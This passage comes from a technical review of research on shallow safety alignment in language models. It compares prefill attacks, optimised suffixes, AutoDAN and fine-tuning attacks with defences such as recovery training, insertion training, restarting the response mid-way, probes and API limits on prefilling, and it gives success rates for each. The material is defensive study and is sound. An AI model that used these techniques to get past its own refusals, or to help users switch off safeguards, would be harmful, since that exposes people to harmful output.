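| Model | Prefill attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most slightly more than one point. On Llama-2, the paper also tested safety recovery examples, which lowered prefill success to 0.8%, too close to 0.5% to favour either method. The improvement also went beyond immediate refusals. Of Qwen3-8B's 384 responses to prefilled requests, the number that were safe and reasoned explicitly about safety rose from 9 to 196.

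### Weighting the words that make a refusal

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, also let the weights depend on the models. They train refusals after partial harmful answers, as safety recovery examples do, but give token $t$ of the refusal the weight:

$$\beta_t=\big(p^*_t\,/\,p^{\text{ref}}_t\big)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $p^*_t$ is the token's probability under a safer model, and $p^{\text{ref}}_t$ is its probability under the reference model. A model trained with DPO stands in for the safer model. The constant $\tau$ is now a temperature that controls how uneven the weights are. With $\tau=1$, if the safer model gives "However" a probability of 60% and the reference model gives it 5%, the weight is 12. A word with the same probability under both models has a weight of 1. The weights are meant to emphasise the words that turn a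 response around, wherever they occur. But if DPO changed the safer model mostly at the start of responses, the largest weights will be there too.

The other half of the objective lowers the probability of the harmful answer. DPO combines both goals in one expression, which Zhao and colleagues identify as a weakness. Its gradient for the refusal is multiplied by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the refusal's log ratio minus the harmful answer's. With $\beta=0.1$ and $m=30$, this factor is about 0.05. A model can reach that margin just by making the harmful answer less likely, and after that DPO barely trains it to refuse. The new objective has a separate refusal term, whose gradient doesn't shrink when the harmful answer becomes less likely.

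Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and report that the models became more resistant to prefills, optimised suffixes and multi-turn attacks, and that the token weights increased this resistance further.

### The same weights on different text

DPO with decay and Young's penalty both weight position $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, although their aims appear to be opposite. At token 100 the weight is 0.14 for DPO with decay and 0.37 for Young's penalty, so both are front-loaded. They differ mostly in the text they apply to. Young's penalty applies to harmful text and trains the model to recover from it. DPO with decay applies to pairs of mostly ordinary answers, so even equal weights at every position wouldn't teach the model to recover from a harmful opening that never appears in those pairs.

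An objective that puts most of its weight on early positions can raise benchmark scores while leaving late positions untrained. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard let the model write its own opening, and a better opening usually leads to a better answer. Neither benchmark makes the model continue from partway through a bad answer.

Qi and colleagues combined the two methods in Llama-2, first training the model to recover and then using the constrained loss to protect the opening of its responses during fine-tuning. After obedience training, attack success was 3.0% with both methods and 8.1% with the constrained loss alone. But it was slightly higher with both after training on harmful examples (5.2% against 4.6%) and on the trigger data (12.7% against 10.9%), so the benefits of the two methods don't simply add up.

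## Does deeper training remove the weak point or move it?

A model that recovers from the harmful openings in its training data may have learned to stop whenever its response turns harmful, or only when the response resembles those examples. Researchers have to test it with longer harmful text, harmful text in other places or other kinds of attack to find out which it learned. Training has deepened the model's alignment if it passes these tests, but has only moved the weak point if failures reappear just beyond what the training covered.

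Most results fall somewhere in between, so it helps to measure how much carries over. Let $f_0$ be the attack success rate without the deeper training and $f_1$ the rate with it. The share of successful attacks that the training prevents is:

$$S=1-\frac{f_1}{f_0}$$

Suppose training on 50-token harmful openings cuts attack success from 80% to 8% at that length, so $S$ is 0.9. If it also cuts success on 200-token openings from 80% to 12%, $S$ is 0.85 at that length, and the model has learned something that generalises to longer openings. If success on the longer openings only falls to 76%, $S$ is 0.05, and an attacker can get around the defence by writing a longer opening.

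### Longer harmful openings

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer prefills than earlier studies. They took harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens from a deliberately misaligned GPT model and had other models continue from various points in them. On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, even in recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

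After a 500-token opening, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the test set, while a version trained on safety recovery examples refused between 47.0% and 61.3%. The trained version refused about 90% of requests after a 100-token opening, the longest in Qi and colleagues' original recipe.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training only moves the failure point deeper. That is right from a defender's point of view, since an attack that works about half the time is still effective. But if this Gemma model's training followed the original recipe, the model kept more than half of its refusals after openings five times as long as any in its training, where the model without recovery training had almost none. The trained model's refusal rate also declined steadily, with no sudden drop at the edge of the training range.

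These figures come from keyword matching on only the next 50 tokens, so a model that finished a 60-token instruction and then refused counted as a failure. The short window misses the most refusals in models that recover slowly. If a model has a 1% chance of starting a refusal at each token, 39% of its recoveries would start within 50 tokens and 87% within 200. But a refusal that comes after 500 tokens of harmful text may be too late to prevent most of the harm.

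Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a deeply aligned model, but its training data aren't public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether training moved its weak point or never extended that far into a response.

Lyu and colleagues offer a more controlled test at shorter lengths. They trained models to refuse after exactly 50 tokens of a harmful answer, then varied that length in testing. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3% after 25 tokens and 4.2% after 50, but 20.6% after 75 and 29.0% after 100, so the weak point reappeared within 25 tokens of the trained length. The rise was more gradual in Llama-2-7B (9.0% after 50 tokens and 20.9% after 100) and in Gemma-2-9B (13.5% and 22.6%).

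Using a single length may have encouraged this. The random lengths in Qi and colleagues' recipe should make a model less likely to associate recovery with one length. Lyu and colleagues mention random lengths as a natural variation but didn't try them.

### Harmful text inside a refusal

Recovery training usually puts the harmful text at the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues also tested models on responses that began as refusals and turned harmful at a random point. Without further training, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B went on to comply more than 75% of the time.

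They then trained Llama-2 in three ways, each time mixing in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI requests, averaged over three training runs, by the number of harmful tokens in the test:

| Training | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | 50 | 75 | 100 | At the start, 25 tokens | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
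| Harmful text at the start | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Harmful text inside a refusal | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |

With plain refusal training, the attack worked just as well partway through a refusal as at the start. The most recent text therefore seems to influence the model more than the opening does, which is a problem for any defence that secures only the first few tokens.

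Training on harmful openings also protects against harmful text inside a refusal, which the model never saw in training, though less well. Lyu and colleagues say the training transfers poorly, and the attack success rates support them, at 18% to 34% inside a refusal compared with 4% to 21% at the start of the response. But the training still prevented 60% to 76% of the attacks inside a refusal that succeeded after plain refusal training, compared with 75% to 95% at the start, so about four fifths of the benefit carried over at every length.

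Training on harmful text inside refusals transferred better to harmful openings than the reverse. It protected against those openings about as well as training on them did, except perhaps when they were 25 tokens long. The result was less clear in other models. On harmful openings, the insertion-trained Gemma-2-9B did worse than the opening-trained version at every length (29.2% against 22.6% at 100 tokens), while the insertion-trained Llama-3.1-8B did better than its opening-trained version at 75 and 100 tokens.

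The insertion test is useful for showing what the model has learned. It adds little to what attackers can already do, because an attacker who can insert text into a refusal can usually put it at the start instead.

### Training against the worst position

For each example, the insertion training searches for the position where the current model is weakest instead of using a random one. Lyu and colleagues call this adversarial safety alignment, after adversarial training in image recognition, where a model learns from inputs altered to cause mistakes.

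For each request $x$, the method cuts a refusal $r$ at 32 random places and adds the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer $h$ after each cut. Let $s$ be one of the resulting texts, together with the request. The method scores it with the margin:

$$\Phi(s)=\frac{1}{n}\log\pi_\theta(h_{51:50+n}\mid s)-\max_{c}\frac{1}{|c|}\log\pi_\theta(c\mid s)$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the next $n$ tokens of the harmful answer. The second is the highest average log-probability among four stock refusals $c$. If the harmful tokens typically have a probability of 0.5 and those of the likeliest refusal have 0.1, the margin is about 1.6. The method picks the text $s^*$ with the largest margin and trains the model to write the refusal from there:

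$$L=-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid s^*)$$

As the model improves at one position, the search shifts to others where the model is still weak, so training keeps targeting the current weak point. But the search only covers cases with 50 harmful tokens inside a refusal, and attacks with 100 harmful tokens at the start of the response still succeeded 21.2% of the time.

The comparison in the table can't show how much the search contributed, because none of the three versions used random insertions without the search. The model may also have learned to copy the refusal instead of judging harm. When harmful text interrupts a refusal, the start of that refusal is still in the context, and the training target is the same refusal from the start. A test with harmful text inside an otherwise harmless answer could rule this out.

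Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, similarly found that inserting a few tokens at any step of a response can substantially change how safely the model continues. They treat shallow alignment as a special case of this. To address it, they train models on simulated interruptions partway through responses, and they report that this makes the models more robust to such insertions and to attacks on the opening.

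Both papers shift training from the finished response to the path the model takes to reach it, an approach sometimes called trajectory-level alignment. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also trains on every token along a path, but only in good responses. Trajectory-level training deliberately takes the model off the good path and teaches it how to return.

### Attacks that training didn't include

The strongest evidence that insertion training really deepens alignment comes from attacks that do not alter the response directly. On 200 HarmBench requests, the success rate of an optimised suffix against Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 34.5% to 2.5% after the training. Two attacks that use another language model to rewrite the request fell from 7.5% and 5.5% to 1.0% each. A fourth attack had succeeded on only 0.5% of requests before the training.

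Bach and colleagues report an even larger fall for the same model. Optimised suffixes succeeded 51.0% of the time before the model received their training and 0.4% after it, compared with 1.6% after training on safety recovery examples. The training used HEx-PHI and the test used AdvBench, so the test requests were new as well. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting rate had a standard deviation of 42.9 percentage points.

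Further refusal training alone could explain some of this, because Lyu and colleagues compared their method only with the original model on these attacks. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that adding harmful openings to the same refusal data made Llama-2 more resistant to suffix attacks.

However, an optimised suffix may be less different from a prefill than it looks. It is usually found by searching for text that makes an affirmative opening likely. If the model writes that opening, it is in much the same position as after a prefill, which recovery training prepares it for.

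Attacks that disguise the request are a harder test because the model may not detect anything harmful to recover from, and the results against them are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that AutoDAN, which generates elaborate jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 94% of requests to the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B and 92% of requests to the original. Recovery training made Llama-2 more robust, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Decoupled Refusal Training, which teaches refusal at every position, made the code-completion attack much less successful, so some ways of training on harmful text do help with disguised requests.

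Defences against prompt attacks can also help against prefills. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests one such defence on affirmative openings of 5 to 25 tokens. Average attack success across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama-3-8B it was still between 83.5% and 87.5%, depending on the length of the opening. If the average gives each model equal weight, the other four must have averaged about 6%, so the method nearly solved the problem in some models and left it almost unchanged in another.

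*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) tries to make a model internalise a safe role, not just learn refusal patterns. It reports that in most of the base models tested, prefills raised attack success much less after this training than after standard fine-tuning.

These tests use fixed attacks, but a real attacker can adapt to the defence. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) evaluated more than 20 prefill strategies in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* and found that they worked consistently against all the major open-weight models of the time. Some large reasoning models resisted generic prefills but failed against ones tailored to them. A test with standard affirmative openings would have overstated these models' robustness.

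### Losing recovery in later fine-tuning

Further training can also remove a model's ability to recover. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. After only 50 updates, the refusal rate after a 100-token harmful prefill had fallen from about 90% to 10%.

This seems to contradict Qi and colleagues' finding that recovery training protected Llama-2 during harmless fine-tuning, but they measured that protection on harmful requests without a prefill. Both results could be true if fine-tuning can remove the model's ability to recover while leaving its opening refusal in place. The models and training data differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

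A company that tests a fine-tuned model with direct requests wouldn't notice the loss. Researchers have also found fine-tuning attacks designed to leave the opening refusal intact.

### Restarting the response from the middle

Zhang and colleagues' own defence needs no training. Every 100 tokens, the software that runs the model makes a temporary copy of the text so far and adds another assistant header to the end of the copy. This header is the marker that normally signals the start of a response. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original response and shows the refusal to the user. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and lets the original response continue.

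They also tried a linear probe, which reads the activations at the added header and stops the response if it detects harm. The table shows the share of requests that Gemma-2-9B refused, or that the defence stopped, after a 500-token harmful prefill:

| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
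| Asking the model if its response was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Added header | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Probe at the added header | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 94.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.9% |

With the added header, Claude Sonnet 4 also refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. Neither model's weights changed, and all the harmful text was still in the context, so the models must have had enough information to refuse. In the middle of a response, they lacked something to trigger the refusal.

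The simplest explanation is that the header makes the model treat the next token as the first in its response. Alignment training taught the model to refuse immediately after this marker, and the software can insert the marker at any depth. If so, the defence works because alignment is shallow, since it gives the model a new opening every 100 tokens. As one would expect, it was less effective in models with weaker alignment, such as a version of DeepSeek-R1.

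### Knowing and acting

Zhang and colleagues go further and say that models inherently know when their own continuation is harmful. Their main evidence is the probe, which they trained on 30,000 labelled conversations, using at most the first 500 tokens of each response. Its accuracy stayed close to 100% on other datasets and at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, so it generalized beyond its training length, which the models failed to do.

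But like the earlier probes, this one shows only that the activations contain enough information to recognise harm, not that the model makes that judgment. Its success is less surprising after hundreds of tokens of openly harmful text, which Llama Guard also catches more than 90% of the time. At the start of the response, with only the prompt available, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped.

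Two findings are better evidence that some part of the model detects the harm. Probes at the added header were consistently more accurate than probes at the last token of the response, although both followed the same harmful text. The intervention also shows directly that the models can use this information to refuse when the header appears.

The gap between detecting harm and refusing is clearest in the DeepSeek model, where the probe detected harm almost every time but adding the header often failed to produce a refusal. This fits Zhao, Huang and colleagues' finding that models have separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. Park and Kim add that how closely a model's activations align with known refusal directions doesn't predict how well the model withstands inserted text. A strong internal signal is therefore not evidence that a model will recover.

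When used as a defence, the probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check, while a separate guard needs nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token response. The probe flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts designed to sound dangerous. That figure must exclude Gemma's own refusals, because the model refuses 14.0% of these prompts without any defence. After 1,000 fine-tuning updates on Alpaca, the probe still stopped more than 99% of responses with 100-token harmful prefills.

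The weakness is now in the software around the model. A company that serves the model can keep the checks running, but anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can turn them off. The effects of recovery training at least stay in the weights, so an attacker has to train the model further to remove them.

### A theory of how deep to go

In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to calculate how deep alignment should be. They model a response as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each state is the text so far, and some states are refusals. The "safety depth" is the position in the response where training places a refusal.

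They assume that refusal is absorbing, meaning that a response that has entered a refusal state never leaves it. They then try to prove that training can bring a model as close to this as one likes. If $Q_0$ is the table of transition probabilities before training and $B$ is a push towards staying in refusal states, the proof uses:

$$Q_T=Q_0+\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{T}\gamma^{\,i}B$$

The constant $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes each push smaller than the last. To bring the chance of leaving a refusal below $\delta$, the theorem requires:

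$$T>\frac{\log(\delta(1-\gamma))}{\log\gamma}-1$$

It also requires $\alpha$ to be above a minimum. In the paper's example, a model in a refusal state stays there with probability 0.7 and leaves with probability 0.3. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives 65 updates, and $\alpha$ has to be above 0.08.

The theorem is weaker than it looks, because the minimum $\alpha$ is just large enough for the total push to exceed the probability it has to remove. The result is therefore close to the claim that a model will stay in refusal if training pushes it hard enough in that direction. In the example, the probability of staying rises to 0.77 after one update and 0.84 after two, but by the sixth the same sum gives 1.04, which isn't a probability, so Kao and colleagues rescale the values.

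A bigger problem is that the theorem only covers staying in a refusal state, while recovery depends on entering one from harmful text. In the example, training leaves the chance of moving from an ordinary state to a refusal unchanged at 0.2. The formula for $T$ also doesn't depend on how much harmful text comes before the refusal, so it can't be used to decide whether training should cover 100 tokens or 500.

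In ordinary use, models rarely begin to refuse and then comply, so it is reasonable to assume that refusal is absorbing. But this assumption fails under some of the conditions that matter most for safety. In the insertion tests, inserted text redirected models that had already begun to refuse, and the coding model that Tian, Li and colleagues fine-tuned often apologised and then complied without any inserted text.

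Kao and colleagues also tried a new kind of training data, which rotates the phrases in each example so that the refusal appears in different places. They trained three small models on 100 harmful requests and scored the models' responses to HEx-PHI, using Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as the judge. Gemma 2B's average safety score was 0.35 without this safety training, 0.42 with refusals at the start, 0.46 with recovery examples and 0.61 with rotation. These scores measure general safety on harmful requests and provide little evidence about depth. Kao and colleagues warn that rotation may make the model less useful and recommend stopping the training as early as possible.

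Their other suggestion is to combine several shallow models. Under majority voting, the permitted failure rate of each model, $p$, depends on the number of models $W$ and the target failure rate $\varepsilon$:

$$p\le\frac12-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2W}}$$

For a target of 10%, five models can each fail up to 2% of the time, while 25 models can each fail up to 29% of the time. A bound like this holds only if the models fail independently. Models with the same shallow weakness would probably fail on the same prefill, so adding more of them would help very little.

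### Developers' tests and limits on prefilling

Developers can also try to prevent users from reaching the weak point. Anthropic used to let customers prefill Claude's responses but has stopped doing so for newer models. Requests with a prefill return an error on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to the *Model Migration Guide*. The replacement the guide lists most often is a setting that controls the output format, which covers ordinary uses such as JSON. A release note from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), confirms that the limit also applies to later models and to Claude on other companies' cloud platforms.

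Anthropic has since restricted changes to earlier parts of a conversation too. *Preserved thinking* says that on several recent models, new accounts can't edit the messages, tools or system prompt around a record of the model's reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to every account. The check normally rejects a request if anything before the reasoning has changed, according to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Its stated purpose is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output, so it isn't primarily a safety measure against harmful prefills.

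Banning prefilling blocks the easiest way to get a harmful continuation, but it doesn't change how the model would continue a harmful opening. A prompt that gets the model to write such an opening itself can still produce the same result. The ban also doesn't protect open-weight models, because their users control the whole response. Struppek and colleagues point out that these models have to rely mainly on their internal safeguards.

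Anthropic still tests its models with prefills. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to prefills and harmful system prompts.

Zhang and colleagues could run their prefill test on Claude Sonnet 4 because its interface still allowed prefilling. Customers can't repeat the test on Claude 4.6 or later models, so outsiders who want to know how deep these models' alignment goes now depend largely on what Anthropic publishes or on special access.
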